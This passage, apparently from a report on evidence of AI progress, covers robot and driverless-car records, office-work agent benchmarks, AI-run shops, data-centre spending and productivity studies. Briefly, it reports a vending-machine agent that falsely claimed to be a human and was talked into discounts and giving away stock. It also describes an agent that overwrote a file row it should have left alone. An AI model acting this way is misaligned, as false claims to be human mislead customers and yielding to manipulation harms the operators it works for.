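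Speed is harder to judge, because companies seldom publish the pace of a person doing the same job. π0.6 packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse, or one every 22 seconds. In BMW's factory in South Carolina, an earlier Figure robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. BMW had fitted the robot's station with extra barriers. Physical Intelligence says one of its videos of a customer's robot plays at double speed.

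### Tests outside the companies

Academic trials are smaller and their results are lower. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) introduced a cheap, reproducible set-up in which robot arms work inside boxes with controlled lighting, and tested seven models in more than 800 attempts of 90 seconds each. ACT, a small model from 2023 without the internet training of a VLA, succeeded in 18% of attempts at ten tasks under familiar conditions and 8% (three of 40) at eight tasks under changed ones. ACT's results show the low end of the field and are a poor guide to the best systems of 2026.

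Laboratory scores can also overstate a robot's ability. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) ran each task ten times and, on longer tasks, gave a third of a point for each of three steps. A robot that always did two steps and never the third would score 67% on clearing a table without ever finishing the job. The results are also imprecise with only ten runs, since a robot that succeeds in eight could have a true success rate anywhere from 44% to 97%.

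Some failures are caused by hardware rather than a lack of intelligence. One of Physical Intelligence's robots could not turn a shirt sleeve the right way out because its gripper was too wide to fit inside. Still, Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, told a conference in August that the largest bottleneck is generalisation (上观新闻's *李飞飞、杨立昆纷纷入局，AI“下一个必争之地”会诞生人类智能吗？* (2026)).

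### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have been AI's longest trial in public spaces. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has carried members of the public without a driver since 2020. Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, and they completed 1.5 million rides in California in September alone, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

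| Crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury (Waymo, to June 2026) | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle (Waymo) | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Serious enough to report to police (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2021–2024) | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The company calculated the figures in the first three rows itself. Its cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 if they had crashed at human rates.

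Waymo has to report even trivial bumps, while human drivers often don't report theirs to the police. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags, and raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be 2.56 and the reduction would still be 74%. The company also weights the human figures towards the districts where its cars drive most, because busy streets have more crashes.

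Crash comparisons also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has the same record as each of them, but it would look twice as bad if the human rate were calculated as crashes divided by total miles. Waymo avoids this by counting crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers.

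The last row comes from a study done outside the company. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the written account of each of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, which is 60% to 75% fewer than human drivers (95% confidence interval). The judgments are subjective and the mileage is Waymo's own figure, but this quite different method gave a result in the same direction.

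IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues had to use human crash rates for the whole urban area, including Oakland, though Waymo drove mainly in the denser city. The 35% figure therefore probably understates the reduction there.

### What the crash rates leave out

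Neither comparison is yet enough to tell whether driverless vehicles have a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues report a human rate that implies about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so Waymo's record of none in their study could easily be luck.

Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, which makes the injury figures look better because those cars had no occupants to hurt. The human average includes people who were drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues consider that a legitimate standard because it reflects how people actually drive, but it is easier to beat than the average for sober, attentive drivers.

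The crash rates reflect the performance of the cars together with the people who help them remotely. Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that about 70 people are on duty at any time to advise cars that meet something ambiguous. They do not steer, and the car can reject their advice. That is too few people to supervise every trip by a fleet of thousands, but all seven companies that a Senate office questioned refused to say how often their remote workers step in, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. In one case that federal investigators examined, a Waymo car relied on wrong information from a remote assistant and drove past a school bus with its stop sign out.

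The most serious restriction is where the cars can go. Waymo runs in specific, mapped areas of 11 American cities (Jacobs, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*), and both comparisons exclude freeways. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a construction zone on a Californian freeway. The next day another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped at police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

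Nobody was hurt in the construction zone, and the episode does not undo the safety record on city streets. But it shows that a system can be much safer than people on average and still mishandle something most people would understand, such as a police officer's raised palm. Because every car runs similar software, a weakness like this affects the whole fleet at once.

### Safe but narrow, general but unreliable

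Engineers describe this difference with a scale of driving automation. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself under certain conditions, and a Level 5 vehicle would drive itself under all conditions. Waymo's cars are at Level 4, and no Level 5 vehicle exists. By comparison, a person who learns to drive in Phoenix can also drive in Boston without further training.

Waymo's driver belongs in the narrow column of the Levels of AGI grid, with the chess engines, and it performs well above the human average on city streets. Figure's robots and π0.7 attempt a wider range of tasks and fail much more often, so they are better evidence about generality but less useful to a customer. Neither case supports the claim that AI can't act in the physical world, but no single machine combines the breadth of the robots with the dependability of the cars.

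### Whether AGI needs physical skill

AGI may not require that machine, since neither Levels of AGI nor the AGI Score requires physical skill. One reason to leave physical skill out is that a better hand would have raised the score of the robot with the wide gripper without making the robot more intelligent.

Some roboticists, by contrast, hold that controlling a body is a large part of intelligence. Martial Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, says in ABC News' *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (2026) that picking up a mug involves the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the contact with the cup. He thinks this is much more complex than predicting the next word. He also says that someone with a sore knee walks a little differently without thinking about it.

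The skill in his example could count as cognitive even though it takes no thought and may not sound like a cognitive task. People also recognise voices and follow speech without deliberate thought, and the AGI Score counts hearing in full. Leaving out movement because it is automatic would mean leaving out much of perception as well.

There are also historical and economic reasons to include it. The AGI Society lists physical challenges among the tests researchers have proposed over the years, including the Coffee Test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's house. Definitions based on economic value, like the one in OpenAI's charter, also support including it.

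Much of the disagreement is over two separate abilities, understanding a physical situation and physically acting on it. A chef who has lost the use of her hands can still run a kitchen by telling others what to do. An AI system could likewise take the Coffee Test by watching through a camera and directing a person who follows its instructions literally. A system that failed would lack knowledge that any cognitive definition of AGI should require. One that passed might still be unable to control a gripper, and whether that counts against it depends on whether the definition is about thinking or about work.

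Including physical skill also raises the question of what counts as one system. The AGI Society warns that when several AI systems demonstrate a set of abilities, no single system necessarily has them all. Claude's proofs, Waymo's crash record and Figure's folded towels come from three separate systems, so together they do not show that any one system is general. π0.7 combines language and movement in a single model, but its language component, at four billion parameters, is much smaller than the models that prove theorems.

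## Tests on real work and on running a business

Accountants, lawyers and designers do much of their work on computers, so researchers can test AI on economically valuable work, the standard in OpenAI's charter, without waiting for better robots. Some researchers give agents samples of professional work and grade the results. Others have had an agent run a real business and tracked its finances.

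### How a work-sample test is built

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on projects that specialists had already completed, usually over days or weeks. More than 250 people contributed. The 1,490 tasks cover 55 fields, based on the US government's list of occupations, and leave out industries whose main work is physical. Each specialist supplies the project's materials and the finished product. The agent gets the materials and the relevant software on a virtual computer, and a program compares its work with the specialist's, which the agent can't see. Many tasks have a minimum condition. For example, an agent scores zero if its instructions for a milling machine would make the tool collide with something, however accurate the finished surface would have been.

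Grading by code is inexpensive and consistent, but it limits the tasks a test can include. Sun and colleagues' guidelines exclude "Design an RPG game with monsters" because no program could check whether the result was right, but they allow reproducing an existing game. Such tests leave out deciding what to make, which is often the hardest part of the job.

Human graders can judge more open-ended work. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) uses 240 freelance projects of known market value from 23 domains, and people judge whether a client would accept the agent's version. GDPval, a test from OpenAI, covers occupations that contribute heavily to GDP and has experts compare the agent's work with a professional's. Researchers report its results as either a win rate or a win-or-tie rate, according to the survey *Work Agents* (2026). If experts prefer the agent's work on 30 of 100 tasks, prefer the professional's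 on 50 and can't choose on 20, the win rate is 30% and the win-or-tie rate is 50%. Two GDPval scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same kind of rate. Neither rate shows whether the losing work was slightly worse or unusable.

Two other tests put the agent in a simulated office. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) has 108 tasks on a computer with mock email, banking and chat services. The tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Trained annotators wrote about 90% of them, drawing on tutorials, online discussions and their own work. In some tasks new messages arrive while the agent is working, and in others a simulated user answers the agent's questions. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), from the software company Zapier, has tasks that span customer databases, inboxes, calendars and messaging platforms. The agent has to follow company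 rules and ignore misleading records. A program checks only whether the right data ended up in the right systems.

### Comparing the scores

When the Remote Labor Index came out in October 2025, agents could automate less than 3% of its projects. The three newer tests began with low scores too, but OpenAI reported much higher ones for Astra in September 2026:

| Test | Launch | Best system at launch, whole tasks only | Same system, with partial credit | GPT-6 Astra |
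|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | April 2026 | Under 10% | Not used | 41.4% |
| Agents' Last Exam | June 2026 | 24.0% | About 42% | 59.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | June 2026 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 72.6% |

The 42% is an average over the three difficulty levels in Agents' Last Exam, weighted by the number of tasks in each.

Astra's 72.6% can be compared with the 20.6% in the same row only if OpenAI counted whole tasks. If its figure includes partial credit, the right comparison is with 54.8%, and the gain is 18 points instead of 52. For Agents' Last Exam, the gain would then be about 17 points instead of 35.

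Even if Astra's 72.6% is a partial score, Astra probably finishes more tasks than its predecessors. In June, the best system on OSWorld 2.0 averaged 43% of the points on the tasks it didn't finish. If Astra did equally well on its unfinished tasks, it finished about 52% of the total. If it averaged 60% on them, it finished only about 32%. Astra therefore finishes somewhere between about a third and nearly three-quarters of the tasks, depending on what the score measures and how well it did on unfinished tasks.

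AutomationBench gives the cleanest comparison. The benchmark's official metric, as *AssetForge* (2026) describes it, counts only tasks that the agent completes in full on the first trial, and no AI model judges the results. If OpenAI used that metric, the success rate on these office routines more than quadrupled in five months, though an agent at that level would still fail most of them.

Agents taking the same test may also have different tools. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) let its agent type commands into a terminal on OSWorld 2.0 as well as click on the screen, whereas the main official baselines typically used only the screen. As with ARC-AGI-3, part of an improvement in score can come from the harness.

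Claude Opus 4.8, the best system when OSWorld 2.0 launched, used about $72 of computing per task. That is about what a person paid $45 an hour would earn in the 1.6 hours the median task takes. The system finished about one task in five, so each finished task cost about $350, not counting the cost of checking which tasks were finished.

### An expense claim that nearly succeeded

One OSWorld 2.0 task shows how an agent can do hours of sensible work and still fail. The user has been to a conference and given a talk at Stanford, and asks the agent to claim back the registration fee, flights and accommodation. The information is spread over several applications. A policy document gives the accounting codes, the receipts are in the user's email, and the charges are in a bank account. The employee number appears only in an earlier claim. One receipt, for four nights in Menlo Park, lists $1,846.00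 for the room, $260.61 for service and $247.38 in tax, for a total of $2,353.99.

The agent found the accounting codes by step 9. It opened the receipts at around step 100, found the employee number at step 139 and checked the charges against the bank records at step 249. It then wrote a short program to assemble the evidence into three documents, filled in five lines of expenses and submitted the claim at step 492. But it got the location for a daily allowance wrong, and the attachments lacked a few required images.

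The claim earned 76% of the available points but would get zero under the stricter score. A finance department would probably send it back, though a person could correct it much faster than preparing it from scratch. Partial credit is therefore a reasonable guide to how much work an agent saves a supervisor, while the strict score is a better guide to whether the supervisor is needed.

*OSWorld 2.0* traces failures like this one to how agents keep track of a long job. They often store what they have learned only in compressed reasoning, and exact details disappear before they reach the final form. They also tend to submit work without checking it. Across the systems studied, agents spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes.

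In another task, the agent didn't keep up with what its employer wanted. It had to fill in a purchase order using rules that a manager kept changing in a chat channel while the agent worked. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the order form intact but missed a late approval. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code and overwrote a row it should have left alone. A human assistant might also miss a message, but most would know to check the chat again before sending the order.

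Some agents do ask when something is missing. In an application that required proof of funds, weaker agents submitted the form without it. Opus 4.7 noticed that the certificate showed too little money, asked the user about it, checked the corrected certificate and submitted the application. It still lost marks because the grading program handled the answer wrongly.

Agents also lack specialist knowledge. Sun and colleagues found that about three-quarters of Opus 4.7's failures on Agents' Last Exam came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Agents often wrote an improvised script where a professional would have used software made for the job. A script can work for a simple file conversion, but it is a poor way to build an engineering model that a colleague will have to edit.

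### A shop and a café

The best-known attempts to let AI run a business come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that studies AI safety. Andon began with a vending machine in Anthropic's office (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026). The agent running it initially lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let employees talk it into steep discounts, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* later manipulated another of Andon's vending agents into giving away its entire stock.

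In April 2026 the company opened a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco. It signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the name and the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. In KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna said the shop could be profitable within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

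After five months, the $100,000 was down to $60,000, according to an SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporter saw the shop's sales on monitors inside it and found that revenue was far below the cost of the AI's tokens. The full loss is probably larger than $40,000. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, so if Luna's budget covered the rent, everything else lost only $2,500, which is hard to believe when sales didn't pay for the tokens. If Andon Labs paid the rent separately and the other losses were steady, the shop had lost about $62,000 after four months and $77,500 after five.

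The goods were part of the problem. The SFGate reporter found board games, paperbacks, soap dispensers and few snacks, and was the only customer when he arrived on a sunny weekday afternoon. To buy a can of Olipop, a soft drink, he had to order it from Luna by telephone, although the clerk standing next to him could have sold it faster. Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops.

Luna also wrote an attendance policy for the staff, then forgot it while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training, but went no further until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna recommended dismissal only after this prompt, and that people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.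 Andon Labs believed this was the first time an AI boss had fired a person. In a blog post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the company described the event as "admittedly one where we had to remind her to act".

Andon Labs formally employs the shop's staff, who do all the physical work, and its operations team still approves significant purchases, according to Moneywise. Luna says in *On Running a Real Business* that no human approved its orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards. Both accounts could be accurate, since those orders were probably small. Felix, one of the clerks, told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he were running the store alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's requests, and it repeatedly asked him to remove what it took for a loose coaster but was an electrical cover built into the floor. Still, he thought Luna was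 a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility over time off. An employee who spoke to Pirate Wires for *the first human fired by ai* called the job the easiest he had ever had.

The company's café in Stockholm also opened in April, with an agent called Mona that ran on Google's Gemini and had a budget of $21,000. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It was much worse at daily ordering. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days there was too much bread, and on others Mona ordered it too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that earlier orders had dropped out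 of the agent's context window, so it was placing new ones without that information.

By mid-May the café had taken $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, including setup costs. In November it was still unprofitable. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days and that Mona's tokens often cost at least as much as the day's takings. The early sales work out at $200 a day or more. Ten customers buying coffee and sandwiches would be unlikely to spend that much, so trade has probably fallen since the opening.

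### What a loss shows about the manager

Many cafés and gift shops with human managers also lose money. If Andon Market kept half of each sale after paying for the goods, it would need to sell $500 a day to cover the rent. Nobody has given a person the same premises, the same budget and a rule that customers must order by telephone, so we can't know how much of the loss Luna caused. The founders are also more interested in finding the limits of AI than in making money from retail, and a business run for profit would probably have changed the checkout by now.

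The shop is also weak evidence about the best current systems, because Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Sun and colleagues tested models in the same harness, Sonnet 4.6 completed 9.9% of the tasks and the best model completed 21.1%. On OSWorld 2.0, Sonnet 4.6 succeeded less than half as often as Opus 4.8 when both took one action at a time. Andon Market may therefore show how a middling model runs a shop, and Astra or Fable 5.2 might do better.

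The individual errors are more informative than the losses. A human manager might choose the wrong stock, but would be unlikely to forget having written the staff handbook or to order supplies without knowing what had already arrived. These failures resemble the lost details in the expense claim, but they occurred over weeks instead of hours. A stock list and a calendar reminder to review attendance, both of which ordinary shops already use, would plausibly have prevented several of them.

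A work sample lets researchers run several models on the same task, repeat each run and change one condition at a time. The business trials allow none of this, but they include problems that most work samples leave out, such as customers who lie, staff who ignore instructions and decisions that can cause trouble months later. A test writer also wouldn't have an answer key for what the residents of one San Francisco neighbourhood want to buy, so an agent could score 100% on Agents' Last Exam and still stock a shop with things that nobody wants.

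### Whether the difference between tidy and messy work is shrinking

A tidy task has a clear goal, the necessary information and a way to tell when it is finished. In messy work, the goal may be vague or change, important facts may be missing, and other people keep altering the situation. Most jobs contain both. For example, an accountant may have to work out which of a client's contradictory spreadsheets is correct before she can do a tidy calculation.

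The two versions of OSWorld can't isolate the effect of messier tasks, because the messier tasks also take people about 48 times as long. In June, Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a checked version of the original test, whose tasks were short and mostly confined to one application, and only 20.6% on the messier new one. By the compounding formula, an agent that completes 83.5% of short tasks would get through 48 in a row only about 0.02% of the time (0.835⁴⁸), so greater length alone could account for the whole drop.

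OSWorld 2.0 concludes from records of the agents' attempts that agents were especially weak when information was hidden, contradictory or changing. The records are good evidence that these conditions cause some failures, but the scores don't show how much they lower performance. Opus 4.7 earned 50.4% of the points on tasks with unstated information, slightly more than its average of 49.1% on all tasks. It also completed three of the ten tasks in which the situation changed midway, a higher rate than its overall 13.9%, though ten is a very small sample and those tasks may have been easier in other respects.

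A better experiment would use matched pairs of tasks. One version of the expense claim would put all the receipts, codes and personal details in a single folder, with instructions that settled every ambiguity. The other would require the same amount of form-filling, but the agent would have to find the same facts across several applications while new messages arrived. If a new model improved on both versions but the difference between its scores stayed the same, it would have become better at the work in general but no better at handling mess.

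Without such pairs, the evidence is mixed. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench is encouraging, because those tasks require an agent to find the right records among misleading ones and apply several layers of rules. Agents can evidently handle more of the complications that test designers know how to include. But Naam's figures for tasks inside AI companies suggest slower progress on real work than benchmark scores imply.

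The shop and café can't show a trend, because each is a different business from the earlier vending machine. Andon Labs could learn more by keeping Andon Market as it is and replacing Luna's model with a newer one, though the season or publicity could also change sales. Several similar shops, some with human managers, would make a better test. In September the company opened a waiting list for Pion, the software it uses to run its businesses, so that others could try it. That could produce many more trials, but they will be hard to interpret if only the owners of successful businesses publish their results.

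## Infrastructure, adoption and economic data

Andon Labs gave the AI agent Luna a budget, a credit card and the authority to hire staff. Few employers would give an agent that much access, and even a highly capable agent can't do the bookkeeping if it can't open the accounts. If AI has little effect on a country's output, limited access could therefore be a reason, as well as weak ability.

Chips, electricity, training data and money limit how fast companies can build better systems. How much people gain from existing systems depends on access to software, well-organised company records, time to check results, liability rules and staff training.

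Cognitive definitions of AGI, such as the one in Levels of AGI, don't count these constraints as part of the gap. Economic definitions do, because a system doesn't outperform people at hospital work if it costs more than the people it would replace or if hospitals may not legally use it. One could read the definition in OpenAI's charter as covering only how well systems would do the work if deployed, but that would make it close to a cognitive definition restricted to paid work.

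Checking is harder to classify. A firm may check an agent's invoices because the agent gets some wrong, which is a shortfall in ability, or because an auditor has to sign them regardless of the error rate. Asking whether the firm would still check if the agent never made a mistake helps distinguish the two.

### Chips, power and money

By summer 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had spent $1.1 trillion on data centres, chips and power since 2023, and were on course to add $745 billion in 2026, according to *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Together with Oracle, they have committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion of this, nearly eight times its total a year earlier.

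The $3 trillion is a poor guide to spending in any one year. Future leases make up $1.3 trillion, and some of them run for 30 years. If they all did, they would cost about $43 billion a year. Other orders make up $1.9 trillion, and some of these are unrelated to data centres, such as content deals at Alphabet and Amazon. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley reached a similar total for seven companies, on top of about $770 billion in debt and leases already on their balance sheets.

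These sums are straining even very rich companies. Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, meaning they invest more cash than their businesses generate. *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big* cites an estimate by the consultants Bain & Company that the industry will need about $2 trillion a year in AI revenue by 2030. The estimate dates from late 2025, when Alphabet expected to invest up to $93 billion that year, and plans have grown considerably since. Much of the expected revenue also depends on two customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, which account for over $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion in orders that the big cloud companies have yet to fulfil, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*.

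Chip makers have partly met demand from AI by supplying less to other buyers. AI systems need a fast type of memory called HBM, and the Greek technology magazine InfoCom reported in August that Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix were prioritizing such higher-value products. That left less ordinary memory for computers, cars and phones.

Electricity supply is slower to expand. In late 2025 some data centres stood idle because they had no grid connection. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030. Although these are small shares of the total, the demand is concentrated in a few places, where utilities have to upgrade the grid and households may end up paying. Oregon has responded by charging large users more.

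In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how much four constraints would limit the training of larger models: power, chip production, training data, and the delays that arise when very many chips work on one model. Power was the tightest constraint, but Epoch still thought that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would be feasible by 2030. That allows growth of about 3.7 times a year from 2023. The estimate is two years old, and it concerns the size of training runs, which need not translate into equal gains in ability.

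Money could run short at about the same time as power. SentiSense's *Big Tech's $3 Trillion Hidden AI Commitments Spotlight Investment Surge* cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest companies' capital spending will rise from $405 billion in 2025 to roughly $750 billion in 2026 and nearly $1.2 trillion in 2027. Growth would slow from 85% to 60%. If it then stayed at 60%, annual spending would reach $4.9 trillion in 2030, or about 15% of current US GDP. Investors would be unlikely to fund that unless AI was already earning revenue on a similar scale, so the pace of building depends on how much people use AI.

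### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. The same holds for other work. If a fraction f of a job becomes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

speedup = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a consultant spends ten hours on a report, four of them writing. If AI makes the writing four times as fast, the writing takes one hour and the report takes seven, for a speedup of 1.43. If AI wrote the text instantly, the report would still take six hours, so the speedup cannot exceed 1.67.

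In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how the gains from AI tools shrink between writing software and publishing it. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The study covered three kinds of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types; interactive agents, which edit code while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone and return the result.

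With all three kinds of tool, developers made 180% more commits (saved batches of code changes), worked on 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases (packaged versions of a program that users can install). If coding became 2.8 times as fast and the whole process 1.3 times as fast, Amdahl's law implies that coding was about 36% of the work.

However, the 180% and 30% figures aren't quite comparable. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not estimate how autonomous agents affect releases, because those agents can't release software directly. It is therefore better to compare the 30% with the 140% rise in commits from autocomplete and interactive agents, which puts the share at 40%.

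| Tools | Rise in commits | Rise in releases | Implied share of coding | Rise in releases if coding took no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 36% | 10% | 34% | 52% |
| Autocomplete and interactive agents | 140% | 30% | 40% | 65% |
| All three | 180% | 30% (without autonomous agents) | 36% | 56% |

These shares agree fairly well with one another. They are also close to the 25% to 35% of software work that Bain attributes to writing and testing code, a figure Dubach cites in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. But the shares depend on what counts as coding. Lines of code rose to 17.3 times their earlier level, and setting s to 17.3 reduces the share to 24%.

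The last column of the table shows why even faster coding would achieve little by itself. If the other 60% of the work became only twice as fast, the first two kinds of tool would be enough to raise releases by 114%.

Amdahl's law assumes that the remaining work stays the same, which is doubtful if people have to review much more code. Demirer and colleagues use a more flexible formula. When output at one stage grows by a factor A, output at the next grows by a factor of

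[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how heavily the next stage depends on the one before it. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is how easily a surplus of one input makes up for a shortage of another. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula is equivalent to Amdahl's law. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, so extra code makes up for a shortage of human effort even less easily than the law implies. If θ is 0.5 and AI doubles the amount of code, Amdahl's law gives 33% more output at the next stage, and an elasticity of 0.25 gives 21%. With unlimited code, the figures would be 100% and 26%. The formula holds human effort at later stages fixed, but a developer who types less has more time to review.

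More app releases don't necessarily mean more useful software. In most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, the number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. A growing share failed to reach even a modest audience. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find the good ones. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they exclude software that companies write for their own use.

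### A company that set out to double its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, tracked one software firm. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double the pull requests they completed, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting. The firm paid for AI tools and set no limit on their use, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound rather than a typical case.

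By April 2026, the average active developer at the firm studied by He et al. was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Some of this increase occurred across the firm, regardless of AI use. By comparing developers only with colleagues in the same month, He et al. estimated that AI multiplied pull requests by 1.46. The gain was about 12% when a developer first adopted AI and grew with use. Monthly spending on Claude Code, one of the tools, rose from $42 to $856 per developer. In April, this came to about $19 per pull request, which is small compared with an engineer's wages.

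The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas splitting work into smaller pieces to double the target number would tend to shrink it. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Both findings are evidence against gaming of the target, but they don't show that the additional code was worth having.

Review became the bottleneck, as the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a person's written review comments fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviews rose from 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so there was no sudden collapse in quality. That figure wouldn't show slower damage, such as a growing body of code that nobody at the firm understands.

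The effect also varied with the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain was not statistically significant. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so their age may not be the cause of the difference.

### Scientific research

Scientists describe a similar shift of work to the later stages. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas et al., 2026) analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and surveyed over 600 researchers, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. If every hour saved were equally useful, that would allow about 21% more work in a 40-hour week. But *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) notes that nearly half of the researchers also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Most of the study's authors work at Google.

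RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"* reports on an October project in which the company Molecule.one connected Gemini 4 Argon to its automated chemistry platform and asked for a way to remove a nitrogen atom from a molecule. The system proposed a reaction within three days and later planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes. Chemists corrected the plan, but neither they nor the AI noticed that two of the ingredients were incompatible, and most of the first experiments failed. After they replaced one ingredient, 37 of 96 attempts worked. The whole project took a month, so planning the experiments instantly would have saved only half an hour. A month is still fast for getting from an idea to a tested new reaction, and much of that speed came from the automated laboratory.

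Drug companies have been slow to use AI in the laboratory. In a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory documents, 13% in automating workflows and experiments, and 1% in the wet lab, according to R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*. The low wet-lab figure could reflect AI's limited capability, a lack of robots, or companies' caution.

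Fields differ most in how easily they can check an idea. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that formal and theoretical subjects will speed up first, because software such as Lean can verify results automatically. The year's mathematical proofs fit that prediction. A drug candidate, by contrast, has to go through trials in people, and an agent can help recruit the patients but can't speed up their response to the drug.

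### From tasks to the economy

Economists differ enormously over what such gains add up to. Daron Acemoglu of MIT made one of the best-known low estimates in 2024, by multiplying the share of the economy's work that AI would affect by the average saving on that work. He assumed that AI would be profitable for about 4.6% of tasks within ten years and would cut their cost by about 14.4%:

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

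On this estimate, total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, would rise by at most 0.66% over a decade. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl quote another version with upper limits of 0.55% for productivity and 0.90% for GDP. They contrast it with a thought experiment by the economist Chad Jones, in which AI that can innovate raises growth to perhaps 10% a year.

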